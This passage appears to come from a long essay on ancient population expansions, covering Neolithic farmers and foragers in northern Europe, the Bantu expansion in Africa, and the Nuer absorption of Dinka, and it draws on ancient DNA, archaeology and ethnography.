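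Something similar happened about 5,000 years ago, when the Corded Ware complex, named for its cord-marked pots, spread across much of Europe. Most of the people who carried it had ancestors among the herders of the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas. In the western Netherlands, Vlaardingen communities adopted the pots but not the burial customs. Olalde and colleagues sampled three people from these settlements. One had no steppe ancestry, and the other two got only 12% to 16% of their ancestry from Corded Ware groups. One of those two was a man with a Y chromosome from the newcomers, so at least one migrant had joined the locals. Three people are too few to show how common this was.

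### Why the delta was different

Harry Fokkens, another lead author, attributes the persistence of foraging partly to the delta's game, fish, fruit and seeds. The land was also badly suited to the kind of farming the LBK had brought. In the logistic model, the farmers' carrying capacity (K) in the wetlands may have been no higher than that of people who fished, hunted and grew some crops. Farmers mostly settled elsewhere. The later farmers of the northeastern Netherlands, for example, chose sandy uplands where archaeologists have found no trace of earlier inhabitants.

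Ecology is probably only part of the explanation, because high hunter-gatherer ancestry extended far beyond the wetlands, up the Rhine and Meuse into western Germany and the Belgian Ardennes. Olalde and colleagues think that people along the waterways often had closer ties with each other than with nearer neighbours on dry land. Some newcomers also lived in the delta without displacing the communities around them. Three people buried at Tiel around 5,700 years ago had only about 20% hunter-gatherer ancestry, and the pottery there resembled that of farmers to the southeast.

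Denmark's coast was also rich in food. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, studied skeletons spanning 7,300 years and found that the foragers there remained genetically much the same for over four thousand years. Farming halted for a thousand years before it reached them, which Allentoft and colleagues call a mystery. They suggest that the sea supported too many foragers for farmers to move in easily, or that the foragers knew how to fight for their territory.

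When farmers reached Denmark about 5,900 years ago, they quickly replaced the foragers. The farmers had 10% to 35% hunter-gatherer ancestry, but their ancestors had acquired most of it before reaching Denmark. Only some later farmers, mostly from about 500 years after the arrival, had ancestry from Denmark's own foragers, and it made up less than about 10% of their total ancestry. A few foragers lived through the change. Ancient Herald's *6,000-year-old Danish hunter-gatherer lived through the arrival of the first farmers* (2026) describes a man of local ancestry from the island of Sejerø who in his teens began eating food from the land, probably from farms. Another man of hunter-gatherer descent, from Dragsholm, ate like a farmer and was buried with a farmer's grave goods.

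Abundant wild food can therefore delay farmers without keeping them out for good. Denmark had easily farmed soils inland, which may explain why its foragers fared worse than those of the delta. The Danish foragers also seem to have taken up little or no farming during their thousand years as the farmers' neighbours. The Swifterbant people of the delta did take up some, which may have left less room for newcomers. With only two regions to compare, we can't tell which of these differences mattered more.

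### Foragers beside farmers in Scandinavia and the Baltic

In Sweden, foragers lived for centuries alongside farmers of the Funnelbeaker culture, which also occupied Denmark. From about 5,400 years ago, the farmers' neighbours included the Pitted Ware people, who decorated their pots with small pits and depended heavily on the sea. Pitted Ware communities lasted for about 1,100 years and spread to northern and eastern Denmark, where they also used farm products.

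Olalde and colleagues note that people in parts of Scandinavia and the Baltic region returned to hunting, gathering and fishing after farming had begun. However, the Pitted Ware people on the Baltic island of Gotland were of hunter-gatherer descent, so there, at least, foraging seems to have continued through a separate population rather than resumed among farmers.

The two peoples did sometimes have children together. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reports two women with recent hunter-gatherer ancestors who were buried in Swedish farmers' tombs. One of them probably had one parent from each people. Both lived near the end of the Funnelbeaker period, when the farmers' society may already have been struggling.

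People with much Anatolian ancestry never had a significant impact along parts of the Baltic coast. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* reports that the population along the lower Dnipro in Ukraine stayed genetically continuous for over 4,000 years, until the end of the Neolithic.

### The farmers lose their land

The wetland communities' long survival ended with the arrival of the Bell Beaker complex about 4,500 years ago. Olalde and colleagues studied 13 people from Bell Beaker sites in the delta and found that 82% to 87% of their ancestry was new to the area. This time, both men and women had migrated. All the men had Y chromosomes of a type that Corded Ware migrants had brought, rather than the older local types. Several centuries may separate these people from the last Vlaardingen individuals in the sample, so the change could have been gradual.

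People from this mixed population, or one very like it, then moved to Britain, and by the Early Bronze Age they had contributed about 92% of the ancestry there. Britain's earlier farmers had contributed at most 8%, and possibly nothing. Between 12% and 19% of the newcomers' ancestry came from the older Rhine-Meuse population, which was itself partly descended from foragers. That older population therefore contributed more ancestry to Britain than the farmers who had built Stonehenge.

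It is hard to tell how fast this happened, because British farmers cremated their dead in the centuries before the newcomers arrived, and cremation destroys DNA. Activity at Stonehenge and Avebury continued for a time after the arrival, and the main cultural changes came only around 4,250 years ago. But people can use a monument without descending from its builders. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* describes a young woman with the ancestry of the Bell Beaker newcomers who was buried in a Gloucestershire barrow about two thousand years after the first burials there.

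In Denmark, people with steppe ancestry replaced the Funnelbeaker farmers about 4,600 years ago. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that the new population got 60% to 85% of its ancestry from the steppe, only 3% to 18% from local Scandinavian farmers, and the rest from farmers further east. People with and without steppe ancestry overlapped only briefly.

A better source of food does not obviously explain this second turnover. Chemical traces in bones show that the first turnover changed the Danish diet from seafood to crops and livestock, but these traces barely changed when the steppe migrants arrived. Land use changed more clearly. Funnelbeaker farmers had repeatedly cleared forest and let it grow back, while pollen from a lake on Zealand suggests that their successors kept some land permanently open for grazing and crops. Permanent pasture might have supported more people, but nobody has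 shown that it did.

### What made room for the newcomers

One possible explanation is that the farmers' numbers had already fallen. Across much of northern Europe, fewer human remains date from between 5,300 and 4,900 years ago, and people stopped building large stone tombs. This decline is separate from the booms and busts that followed the arrival of farming.

Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, looked for signs of it in a tomb at Bury, north of Paris, that held 316 people. One group used the tomb until about 5,000 years ago, and after a break another group began burying its dead there. DNA from 132 individuals ruled out full continuity between the two groups. Over 80% of the second group's ancestry came from a population that had spread north from Iberia through southern France. These newcomers were also farmers, and they arrived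 several centuries before anyone with steppe ancestry.

At Bury, farmers largely replaced other farmers. Pollen suggests that forest in the region grew back between about 4,900 and 4,500 years ago, as it would on abandoned fields. That period is too long to date the abandonment precisely, and it overlaps with the newcomers' use of the tomb. Forest also returned in Denmark, Sweden and Germany, though not everywhere at the same time. The team suggests that people from both Iberia and the steppe expanded into the space left by the decline.

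If so, growth rates would have mattered more than they did when the first farmers met foragers on land that was already full. Suppose Britain had two surviving locals for every migrant, and the migrants' descendants grew one percentage point a year faster than the locals. They would make up 92% of the population after about 315 years. If both groups grew at the same rate, the migrants would have had to outnumber the locals by more than eleven to one from the start to reach the same share. The ancestry figures fit either case, and a growth gap could come from extra births among the newcomers or extra deaths among the locals.

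#### Plague

Plague might have caused the decline. Seersholm and colleagues (2024) tested the remains of 108 people from nine Scandinavian tombs and found plague bacteria in 18 (17%). The real rate was probably higher, because DNA tests miss many cases even among known plague victims. At Frälsegården in western Sweden, where 28% of the farmers tested positive, the team reconstructed a family tree spanning six generations. Plague had struck three times in about 120 years. One strain appeared only in the last two generations of one branch of the family, and the team thinks it may have wiped that branch out.

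There are also reasons to doubt that plague emptied the land. The family survived the first outbreak, and someone lived to bury the later victims. The ages at death in the tombs do not suggest a catastrophe. The strains lacked a gene that helps the bacterium survive in fleas, so they probably did not cause bubonic plague. Related strains later circulated in Eurasia for two thousand years without much effect on population size. Seersholm and colleagues conclude only that plague could have contributed to the decline. At Bury, 4% of the people from the first phase tested positive, although victims of a severe epidemic might have been left out of the tomb.

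Early plague could certainly kill. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) reports plague in 18 of 46 people from four Siberian cemeteries. In the two cemeteries with several cases, unusually many of the dead were children, with deaths peaking between the ages of about 7 and 11. These people were mobile hunter-gatherers with no livestock, living thousands of kilometres from Europe's farmers. Outbreaks therefore did not require crowded farming villages, which makes it harder to treat plague as a special weakness of farmers. To explain the turnovers, plague would have had to hit the farmers harder or earlier than it hit the newcomers.

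#### Violence

Allentoft and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that this was a violent time in Denmark and elsewhere. Killings could have reduced the local population directly or driven survivors from their land, but it is difficult to link particular deaths to the newcomers. One of the first men buried at Bury had three skull wounds, probably from an axe, and he died well before the population changed, so farmers evidently killed each other too.

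A combination of decline and migration, with some violence, fits the evidence better than any single cause, but the mix probably varied from place to place. Olalde and colleagues say they do not know what set off the Bell Beaker migrations.

### How long an advantage lasts

Anatolian farmer ancestry was dominant in Denmark for about 880 to 1,100 years, or fewer than 50 generations. The farmers' way of life had outcompeted foraging on good soil, and they were still growing crops when other people who also farmed and herded replaced them.

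The history of northern Europe is a problem for the idea that the most expansionist communities end up holding nearly everything. For that to happen, the same communities must keep their advantage as they spread to new places and meet new rivals. The farmers' advantage was weak at the edge of the Rhine delta, and a thousand years after they took Denmark, another group replaced them there.

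## The Bantu expansion in Africa

Around the time that farming reached northern Europe, people living near today's border between Nigeria and Cameroon began to spread south and east. Their speech developed into the Bantu family of more than 500 languages, which about 350 million people now speak across the southern half of Africa. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella et al., 2024) dates the start of the spread to between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. *Reconstructing Prehistoric African Population Structure* (Skoglund, Thompson et al., 2017) puts the arrival of Bantu-speaking farmers at about 2,000 years ago in eastern Africa and 1,500 years ago in southern Africa.

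"Bantu" is a linguist's label for a group of related languages. Their speakers have never formed a single nation and range from forest gardeners to the cattle-herding Himba of Namibia. The expansion took a hundred generations or more, and most migrants probably moved only as far as the next piece of good land. They met foragers almost everywhere, and also herders in the east and south. Some of these peoples left almost no descendants, while others still live as separate communities.

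### Through the rainforest

The Bantu expansion ran mainly from north to south, unlike most large expansions of recent millennia, which ran east or west through similar climates. A belt of rainforest lay in the way, and linguists have two main accounts of how the languages got past it. In the "early split" account, the eastern branch separated near the homeland and went around the north of the forest. In the "late split" account, the first migrants went south through the forest, and the branches separated only afterwards.

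Fortes-Lima and colleagues simulated the expansion a million times, with the northern route open, the southern route open, or both, and compared the results with the DNA of living Africans. The northern route alone fitted worst, with an r² of 0.19. The southern route alone (0.34) fitted only slightly better than both together (0.32), so the test is evidence against a purely northern route but doesn't rule out that some people went that way. *Phylogeographic analysis of the Bantu language expansion supports a rainforest route* reconstructs the migration from the family tree of the languages, and also places its route through the forest, around 4,400 years ago.

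Some researchers have argued that a drier climate made the expansion possible by opening up the forest, but the openings came too late to explain the first migrants, though they may have helped later ones. *Climatic and cultural changes in the west Congo Basin forests* reports that the forest broke up between about 3,000 and 2,000 years ago, which probably sped up the movement south. It also reports that people from Cameroon moved down the coast into Gabon and Congo earlier, about 3,500 years ago, and the linguistic date is earlier still.

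Iron also doesn't explain how the expansion began. *Pahon Cave, Gabon* dates the start of the Iron Age in Central Africa to between 2,800 and 2,600 years ago at the latest, and the earlier migrants along the coast had pottery and polished stone hoes. Iron axes would have made it much easier to clear trees. The number of archaeological sites in the western Congo Basin rose sharply between 2,000 and 1,600 years ago, when people there had iron. Better technology may therefore have strengthened an expansion that was already under way.

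It is less clear how much the first migrants farmed. Pearl millet, cowpea and fonio, a small-grained cereal, have names of Bantu origin, which suggests that crops helped the languages spread. But pearl millet grows poorly in wet forest. Breton, Barham and colleagues (2024), in *BaTwa populations from Zambia retain ancestry of past hunter-gatherer groups*, link the migration only partly to farming, and more strongly in its later stages. If the first migrants fished and gathered as much as they farmed, the land would not have supported them at much higher densities than the foragers they met.

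Evidence for crops is better further east, though still thin. In western Kenya, archaeologists found West African cowpea about 2,300 years old with Urewe pottery, a style often associated with Bantu speakers. In western Rwanda, sorghum, pearl millet and cowpea appear after about 1,700 years ago. *Cultural, economic, and settlement shifts over the last 9,000 years* treats the link between this pottery and Bantu speakers as contentious, and cautions that the finds don't show how much of their food people grew.

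Cameroon is a little over 4,000 km from the east coast of South Africa. If the journey took 2,500 to 4,500 years, the front averaged about 0.9 to 1.6 km a year, close to the speed at which farming crossed Europe. Fortes-Lima and colleagues infer a fairly steady pace, because the dates at which Bantu speakers mixed with local people become more recent with distance from the homeland. However, distance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those dates, so the expansion could still have included many halts and leaps.

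### A chain of founding groups

Fortes-Lima and colleagues collected DNA from 1,763 people, of whom 1,526 were Bantu speakers from 147 populations in 14 countries. They also sequenced the genomes of 12 people who lived in Zambia and South Africa in the Late Iron Age, between about 690 and 100 years ago. Most researchers already agreed that Bantu languages had spread through the migration of people, known as demic diffusion, but the team wanted to know what form the migration took.

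In a serial-founder migration, a small group leaves home and starts a new settlement, which grows until a small group leaves it in turn. Each group carries only a sample of the gene variants in the settlement it left. Rare variants easily get left behind, and later growth does not bring them back. Geneticists often measure diversity by heterozygosity (H), the chance that two copies of a gene, drawn at random from a population, differ. N founders carry 2N copies, so two copies drawn from their children's generation have a chance of 1/(2N) of descending from the same one. On average, then, each founding event reduces diversity to

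H′ = H(1 − 1/(2N))

With 50 founders at each step, the population loses 1% of its remaining genetic diversity per step, or about 18% over twenty steps. With 10 founders, it would lose about 64% over twenty steps. Diversity should therefore fall steadily with distance from the homeland.

The main rival to the serial-founder model is isolation by distance, in which people mostly have children with partners from nearby. Both models predict that neighbours will be more alike genetically than people who live far apart, but only the serial-founder model predicts that diversity will fall along the route of the expansion. Earlier studies of Bantu speakers had not found this fall, possibly because mixing with local people had added new variants along the way and hidden the loss.

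The team therefore used a program that infers where each stretch of a person's DNA comes from, and removed everything that did not look west-central African. They then measured genetic diversity in the 49 populations with at least 70% west-central African ancestry. Diversity was highest in the west and declined towards the east and south. The team also found marked founder events in 19 populations. These were especially strong among the Himba and Herero of Namibia, perhaps because of long isolation or a custom of marrying within the group.

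Diversity also fell, though less clearly, when the team kept local ancestry in the analysis. Mixing with local people had evidently restored little of the diversity that the founders lost. Either the migrants mixed little, or their descendants moved on before much mixing had taken place. Fortes-Lima and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the ancestry that Bantu speakers acquired is mostly regional. People in the Democratic Republic of Congo have ancestry from rainforest foragers, people in Kenya and Uganda have some from Afro-Asiatic speakers, and people in the far south have some from southern foragers and herders. If the migrants had mixed heavily in the forest, their descendants would have carried forest ancestry all the way to South Africa.

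This resembles the pattern in central Europe, where mixing also increased after the front had passed. But the DNA of living people is an imprecise record of past migrations. Fortes-Lima and colleagues acknowledge that several migrations from the same homeland along similar routes could produce the same fall in diversity as a single chain of settlements.

### Replacement in Malawi and mixture further south

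Present-day Malawians have little if any ancestry from the foragers who once lived there. Skoglund and colleagues studied seven of these foragers, who lived between about 8,100 and 2,500 years ago and belonged to a distinctive population that lasted at least 5,000 years. As far as the team could tell, present-day Malawians get all their ancestry from the Bantu expansion. Breton and colleagues cite evidence that twelve Bantu-speaking populations in neighbouring Mozambique also have little or no ancestry from earlier foragers.

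The Malawian DNA can't show how quickly this happened, because none of it comes from the time between the last of those foragers and the present. Archaeology in the Luangwa valley, just across the border in Zambia, suggests it could have been slow. Farmers may have reached the valley by about 100 CE, and foragers lived there until about 1700, so the two may have coexisted for some sixteen centuries. The Bisa and the Kunda, who farm there now, mention foragers in their oral history, but most of their maternal and paternal lineages are of types typical of Bantu speakers, with few traces of the foragers.

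On the east African coast, newcomers and locals did mix, but late. Skoglund and colleagues found that a woman who lived about 600 years ago on the island of Pemba, off Tanzania, had more western African ancestry than the present-day Bantu speakers from Kenya in their study. They estimate that the Kenyans' ancestors mixed on average between 800 and 400 years ago, a thousand years or more after farmers had arrived.

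The Khoe-San are the southern African foragers and herders whose languages are rich in click consonants. In *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of 28 people who lived in South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Those who lived more than 1,400 years ago had only local ancestry. The first outside ancestry in the sample resembles that of east African herders, so Bantu-speaking farmers were not the only newcomers.

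Sixteen of the 28 people lived between about 600 and 100 years ago. Two of them, who lived only a few centuries ago, still had only the old local ancestry. Eight had mostly local ancestry with some from eastern Africa or Europe, and six had substantial western African ancestry with smaller local shares. So a thousand years after farmers reached the region, people with very different mixtures were living in what is now South Africa. Even among 25 living Khoe-San people whom researchers chose for having the least outside ancestry, the old local share averages about 79%.

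Bantu speakers in the far south have a good deal of Khoe-San ancestry. *African KhoeSan ancestry linked to high-risk prostate cancer* found that the share ranged from almost nothing to 20.8% among 68 Black South African men. *Complex Patterns of Genomic Admixture within Southern Africa* found mixing in both directions, with significant Khoe-San ancestry in the Bantu-speaking Xhosa and significant Bantu-related ancestry in the !Xun, a Khoe-San people.

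Evidence from maternal lineages supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting the African mtDNA landscape through complete mitochondrial genomes* (Lankheet, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compiled 4,788 complete mitochondrial DNA sequences. L0d, a lineage typical of the Khoe-San, occurs in 8.8% of the Bantu speakers in the collection. Since L0d is found only in southern Africa, its share among Bantu speakers there must be higher.

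### Foragers of the forest and the wetlands

Rainforest foragers, such as the Aka, Baka and Mbuti, have remained separate from the farmers around them. *Social ties in the Congo Basin* estimates that they and Bantu-speaking farmers last had a common ancestral population about 70,000 years ago, and they are still genetically distinct. But the Aka speak a Bantu language, and the Baka and Efe speak languages from other families that also include farmers' languages. If their ancestors had languages of their own, none survives. Someone who counted only languages would wrongly conclude that these peoples had disappeared.

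In Zambia, the name BaTwa covers several groups of fishers and foragers whose neighbours regard them as different. Breton and colleagues tested whether the BaTwa descend from Zambia's earlier foragers. They sampled 40 people from the Kafue Flats and 40 from the Bangweulu wetlands, and compared them with three farming peoples, the Bemba, Lozi and Tonga. Because the BaTwa face stigma and are often reluctant to use the name in front of farmers, the researchers asked people about their clans instead.

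Forager-like ancestry made up about 31% of the total in the Kafue BaTwa and 19% in the Bangweulu BaTwa, but only 11% to 13% in the farmers. A method that counted only ancestry like that of the Ju/'hoansi, a Khoe-San people, gave 21% and 10% for the two BaTwa groups and 0.3% to 4% for the farmers. No living or ancient population in the comparison closely matches the BaTwa's forager ancestry, which probably comes from local foragers who no longer exist as an unmixed people.

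Most of the BaTwa's ancestry therefore comes from the same source as their neighbours'. They also speak Bantu languages, and in the Bangweulu wetlands they speak the same one as the Bemba, but they remain a separate community with a low status. Genetic absorption can happen without social absorption, so a people with mostly newcomers' ancestry may still count as the descendants of the earlier inhabitants.

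Land that was hard to farm seems to have helped foragers persist, as it did in the Rhine-Meuse delta. Both BaTwa groups live on seasonally flooded land that is difficult to reach. The Luangwa valley, where foragers held on for so long, had plenty of game. It also had tsetse flies, which spread a disease fatal to cattle and may have kept herders' numbers down.

### Trade, patronage and marriage

In the twentieth century, ethnographers in the Congo Basin described foragers who traded meat, honey and labour to farming villages for crops, iron and salt. A forager family was often the client of the same farming family for generations. Nobody knows how old these arrangements are, but Central Africa's foragers gave up stone tools at some point, and trade with farmers would have been the easiest way to get metal ones.

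Farmers who want meat and honey from forest that they can't easily cultivate have reason to keep foragers there, whereas a conqueror who wants land has reason to remove the people living on it. Trade also gave foragers a reason to learn the farmers' languages, and after some generations their children might speak nothing else. Clientship could preserve a forager community for centuries while making it dependent on people who looked down on it.

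Marriage could shrink a forager society without bloodshed. Suppose farmers initially outnumber foragers ten to one, and one forager woman in ten marries into a farming village each generation. If the women who stay only replace themselves, the forager population falls by 10% a generation, to about a third of its original size after ten. By then, only about 6% of the farmers' maternal lineages, and 3% of their total ancestry, would come from foragers. Farmers with hardly any forager ancestry, like those in Malawi, could therefore have absorbed many of the women in a much smaller forager population.

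The DNA supports part of this picture. Most of the BaTwa men have Y chromosome types common among Bantu-speaking farmers. Comparing the X chromosome with the rest of the genome also suggests that the BaTwa's western African ancestry came more from men and their forager ancestry more from women. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Rhine-Meuse delta, where farming women joined forager communities. The BaTwa have so much farmer ancestry that some children of farming men and forager women must have grown up among the foragers.

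As in Europe, the DNA can't show how much coercion was involved. Forager men may have lost the chance to have families because farmers killed them or because women preferred richer husbands. Acidic forest soils also destroy bone, so archaeologists have few early skeletons to examine for wounds. The long coexistence in Zambia makes a rapid conquest unlikely there, but it isn't evidence that relations were peaceful.

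### Growth and disease

Lankheet and colleagues used the branching of maternal lineages to estimate how the effective number of women changed over time. Among Bantu speakers as a whole, this number began to grow about 3,000 years ago and had roughly tripled by its peak about 1,800 years ago. In the southwestern branch of the language family, growth began around 3,000 years ago, some 1,800 years later than in the eastern branch, and has not levelled off.

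A threefold rise over 1,200 years is only about 0.09% a year. As in Europe, average growth this slow can't explain how fast the front moved, so the pioneers must have multiplied much faster or moved unusually far. Lankheet and colleagues point out that the estimate would also rise if Bantu speakers took in women from other peoples. Because growth from births is hard to separate from absorption, the estimate doesn't show that Bantu speakers had a higher r than the foragers.

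Disease may have given the newcomers an advantage that had little to do with their culture. Jakobsson and colleagues searched seven complete genomes of ancient southern Africans for two gene variants, one that protects against malaria and one against sleeping sickness, and found neither in any of them. Both variants were present in the region about 500 years ago among people with western African ancestry. Foragers without these variants would have suffered more wherever the two diseases spread, and settled villages tend to make malaria worse.

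This only suggests that foragers were vulnerable, since nobody has shown that either disease killed large numbers of them. Parts of South Africa are also too cool or dry for malaria, and disease could hinder farmers too, as tsetse-borne disease did in the Luangwa valley. Still, inherited protection would have helped Bantu-speaking migrants whatever their values or institutions, so their success is weak evidence that the more expansionist culture wins.

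### Languages that moved without their speakers

The BaTwa and the Aka adopted Bantu languages without disappearing as peoples. Occasionally the shift went the other way. The Damara of Namibia have a genetic profile like that of Bantu speakers but speak a Khoe language, which belongs to one of the Khoe-San language families.

Bantu languages also replaced each other. The Kololo, a Sotho-speaking group from what is now South Africa, conquered the Lozi kingdom in western Zambia around 1840. The Lozi overthrew them in 1864 but kept a form of their language, which is now the region's common language. On a linguistic map, a conquest that lasted about 25 years could look like a large migration.

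Fortes-Lima and colleagues tested how well languages and genes match across the whole expansion. For each pair of Bantu-speaking populations, they measured how far apart the two live and how much their languages and their DNA differ. Geographic distance was strongly correlated with difference in language (0.65) and weakly with difference in DNA (0.17). Differences in language and DNA were practically uncorrelated with each other (0.01). Later migrations may have changed the languages of settled areas without replacing all the people, or speakers of distantly related Bantu languages may have had children together.

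Later movements mattered in some places. Fortes-Lima and colleagues sequenced Late Iron Age people from South Africa and found that they resemble the Bantu speakers who live there now, which suggests that the population has been fairly stable for about 700 years. The individuals from Zambia are more varied and resemble people from a much wider area, as one would expect at a crossroads. *Dense sampling of ethnic groups within African countries reveals fine-scale genetic structure* also finds evidence for several waves of expansion.

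### Collapse and resettlement in the Congo rainforest

In 2021 the archaeologist Dirk Seidensticker of Ghent University and his colleagues published a study of 1,149 radiocarbon dates linked to 115 pottery styles, from 726 sites in and around the Congo rainforest. According to AfricaMuseum's *Prolonged disease epidemic possibly caused population collapse in Central Africa*, they found two periods of intense human activity, from about 800 BCE to 400 CE and from about 1000 to 1900 CE. Between 400 and 600 CE, the population collapsed across the region. These findings are evidence against many accounts that had long treated the Bantu expansion as one advance that filled the forest and then moved on.

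The cause is uncertain. The team considers a long epidemic possible, but no one has identified the disease. Counts of radiocarbon dates can mislead, as they can in Europe, because archaeologists have searched some periods and places more thoroughly than others. The pottery strengthens the case for a real break in settlement, which should interrupt local styles as well as reduce the number of dates. But pottery is a better guide to farming villages than to forager camps, so we don't know whether foragers suffered as badly or regained some of the forest while the villages were empty.

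The DNA of living people fits a later recovery. Fortes-Lima and colleagues found signs that most Bantu-speaking populations grew over the past 10 to 30 generations. At about 29 years per generation, this growth began around 1150 CE at the earliest, within the second period of activity. But populations outside the forest show the same signs, so resettlement of the forest can't fully explain the growth.

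If the collapse was as severe as the dates suggest, many Bantu speakers in the forest today descend from people who moved in long after the first farmers. The family tree of their languages may then partly reflect this resettlement, making it less reliable evidence of the original route. The first villagers had crops and, for more than a thousand years, iron, yet they lost much of the forest, and there is no sign that a faster-growing rival drove them out. Bantu speakers hold most of that land today partly because other Bantu speakers, at the edges of the forest or beyond it, could resettle it.

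## Nuer and Dinka: expansion without better technology

The Nuer took over much of the Dinka's land in about seventy years. Both peoples herded cattle and grew grain on the flood plains of the upper Nile, with similar tools and closely related languages, and neither had a state. The farmers who spread across Europe and southern Africa could usually live more densely than the foragers they met, but the Nuer had no such advantage over the Dinka. Their expansion is therefore a good case for asking whether culture alone can decide who ends up with the land.

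The most detailed study is *The Nuer Conquest* (Kelly, 1985). By Kelly's figures, as given in a review by Schneider (1988), Nuer territory grew from 8,700 square miles (about 22,500 square kilometres) in 1818 to 35,000 square miles (about 90,600 square kilometres) in 1890. The Nuer also overran land of the Anuak, a people further east. Guns played little part, as the Nuer armed themselves with imported firearms only around the start of the twentieth century, according to *Marking Nuer Histories* (Stringham, 2016), a study based largely on Nuer oral traditions.

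### Bridewealth and pasture

When a Nuer man marries, his relatives give cattle to the bride's relatives as a payment called bridewealth. The Dinka also paid bridewealth, but Kelly argued that the ideal payment was larger among the Nuer, and he attributed the whole Nuer expansion to this difference.

A family that expects to hand over more cattle has to keep a larger herd, well beyond what it needs for food. But the dry-season grazing near permanent water limited how many cattle the Nuer could keep. *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940) describes how they spent the rains in villages on ridges and knolls, while the land between them lay more or less flooded for six months. After the rains, they burned the old grass to bring up new pasture and moved into small camps. As the drought grew severe, people and cattle gathered at the few places with permanent water.

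With more cattle per person, the Nuer ran short of dry-season pasture sooner than the Dinka did. They raided the Dinka for cattle and moved onto their grazing land, but this solved the problem only for a while. Captured cattle allowed families to make larger marriage payments, herds grew to fill the new pasture, and the Nuer needed more land again. The Dinka aimed for fewer cattle, so they could stay within the pasture they had.

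Evans-Pritchard and others had explained the expansion by population pressure, but Kelly argued that the pressure came from cattle. A pasture that feeds 12,000 cattle can support 6,000 people who want two each, but only 4,000 who want three. The Nuer's high bridewealth, paid in cattle, raised the number they wanted and so lowered their carrying capacity (K). In the logistic model, the group with the lower K shrinks when the land is full. If Kelly is right, the Nuer won despite a disadvantage that should have made them lose the land in a peaceful contest, so force or recruitment must have made up for it.

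Schneider found the argument intriguing but hard to accept. He complained that the book never gives a ratio of cattle to people, though the argument depends on it. He also doubted that the Nuer kept so many cattle in order to exceed the ideal payment and gain prestige. Large herds are also useful insurance against drought and disease, for example, though the Dinka had the same reason to want them. The missing ratios are the more serious problem, because without figures from before the expansion, it is hard to tell whether large herds caused it or resulted from it.

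### Kinship and war

Bridewealth might explain why the Nuer wanted more pasture, but they still had to take it from people with similar weapons. Sahlins (1961), in *The Segmentary Lineage*, attributed their success to how they organized kinship. In a segmentary lineage, people trace descent from shared ancestors and side with closer kin, so brothers stand together against cousins, and cousins against second cousins. As AnthroBase's *Segmentary lineage* explains, even very distant kin put their conflicts aside when outsiders threaten them. A quarrel over one pasture could draw in many Nuer communities without a chief or king to summon them. Dinka groups that did not unite on the same scale would have faced this alliance one at a time.

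Sahlins thought that such a system develops among people who are pushing into land that others already hold, whereas the Dinka had spread through more open country. On that view, the lineage system was partly a product of expansion, so it can't fully explain how the expansion began. Sahlins reserved the term for very few societies, chiefly the Nuer and the Tiv of Nigeria. With so few examples, nobody can check how often peoples organized this way failed to expand.

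Peoples have also expanded without segmentary lineages. *A journey made them* describes the Mursi of southwestern Ethiopia, who gained ground at the expense of their neighbours, the Bodi, though neither people had such lineages. The two lived in much the same country and had similar political organization, and the Mursi did not think of themselves as the more warlike. Someone who studied only the Mursi could easily have credited one of their customs with their success.

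The Nuer did not always unite against outsiders, and one of their most successful migrations relied on help from Dinka. According to the traditions that Stringham collected, a young man named Latjor, from the Jikany confederation of Nuer, explored the country far to the east. There he made a pact with a Dinka warrior, Padiet Gakgak, who offered him access to empty plains. When Latjor came home, the Jikany were short of pasture and turned first to the Bul, a neighbouring Nuer confederation to whom they traced a tie by marriage. The Bul restricted their grazing or refused it. Around 1828 Latjor led a party east. Some Dinka joined it, and their kin gave it safe passage for part of the journey.

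The Nuer did not win every battle, either. They initiated young men in groups and named each group after an event of the time. One name from shortly after 1828 refers to a gushing spear wound, and another, from about 1840, to an eagle's cry over dead warriors. People have little reason to invent defeats for their own ancestors, so these names are good evidence that the Nuer were not simply better fighters. But the names can be ambiguous. Stringham reports that one from the 1830s could refer either to territorial conquest or to the sexual frustration of men who had waited too long to marry.

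### Dinka who became Nuer

Stringham calls the "Nuer conquests" a cliché. In his account, small parties of Nuer moved east between 1828 and the mid-1860s and absorbed tens of thousands of people, mostly through marriage and initiation. Many of those absorbed were Padang, a cluster of Dinka groups in the east, and others were Anuak or Koma. So many joined that men born into Nuer lineages were becoming a minority in their own communities.

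Initiation made this possible. In a rite called *gaar*, a specialist cut six parallel lines across a young man's forehead. The scars made him eligible to marry and entitled him to ask a fellow initiate for a cow towards his bridewealth. From about 1800, several Nuer confederations shared the same series of initiation groups, so more people could contribute to a poor man's bridewealth. In some places, young men could appeal to a specialist who decided when to open a new group, which made it harder for older men with several wives to keep them waiting.

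A poor Dinka bachelor faced a high bridewealth among the Nuer, but he also gained people who might help him pay it. In one family's tradition, Nuer women rejected Padang men who lacked the scars. Deng Nhial, whose family was once Dinka, told Stringham that the elders of his great-grandfather's time tried to keep their young people at home. They ritually burned an axe to show that marriages within the group, previously regarded as incest, were now allowed. Deng Nhial's grandfather rejected the new rule, took the scars and married a Nuer woman.

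No census records how many Nuer had Dinka ancestors, but the growth in territory gives a rough idea. If the density of settlement stayed the same, the population quadrupled along with the territory in 72 years, growing just under 2% a year. If births alone added 1% a year, the population would have doubled without newcomers, and about half of the Nuer in 1890 would have been people who had joined or their descendants. At 1.6% a year, the average that Gurven and Davison found in ten living small-scale populations, the share would be about a fifth. Both shares would be lower if the Nuer settled the new land less densely than the old.

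The Nuer therefore grew quickly partly by absorbing Dinka, and each person who changed sides both added to the Nuer population and reduced the Dinka population. Suppose two neighbouring groups have 10,000 members each, and births and deaths balance in both. If 1% of the second group joins the first every year, the first will outnumber the second by three to one after about 69 years, even though neither has had more surviving children than the other.

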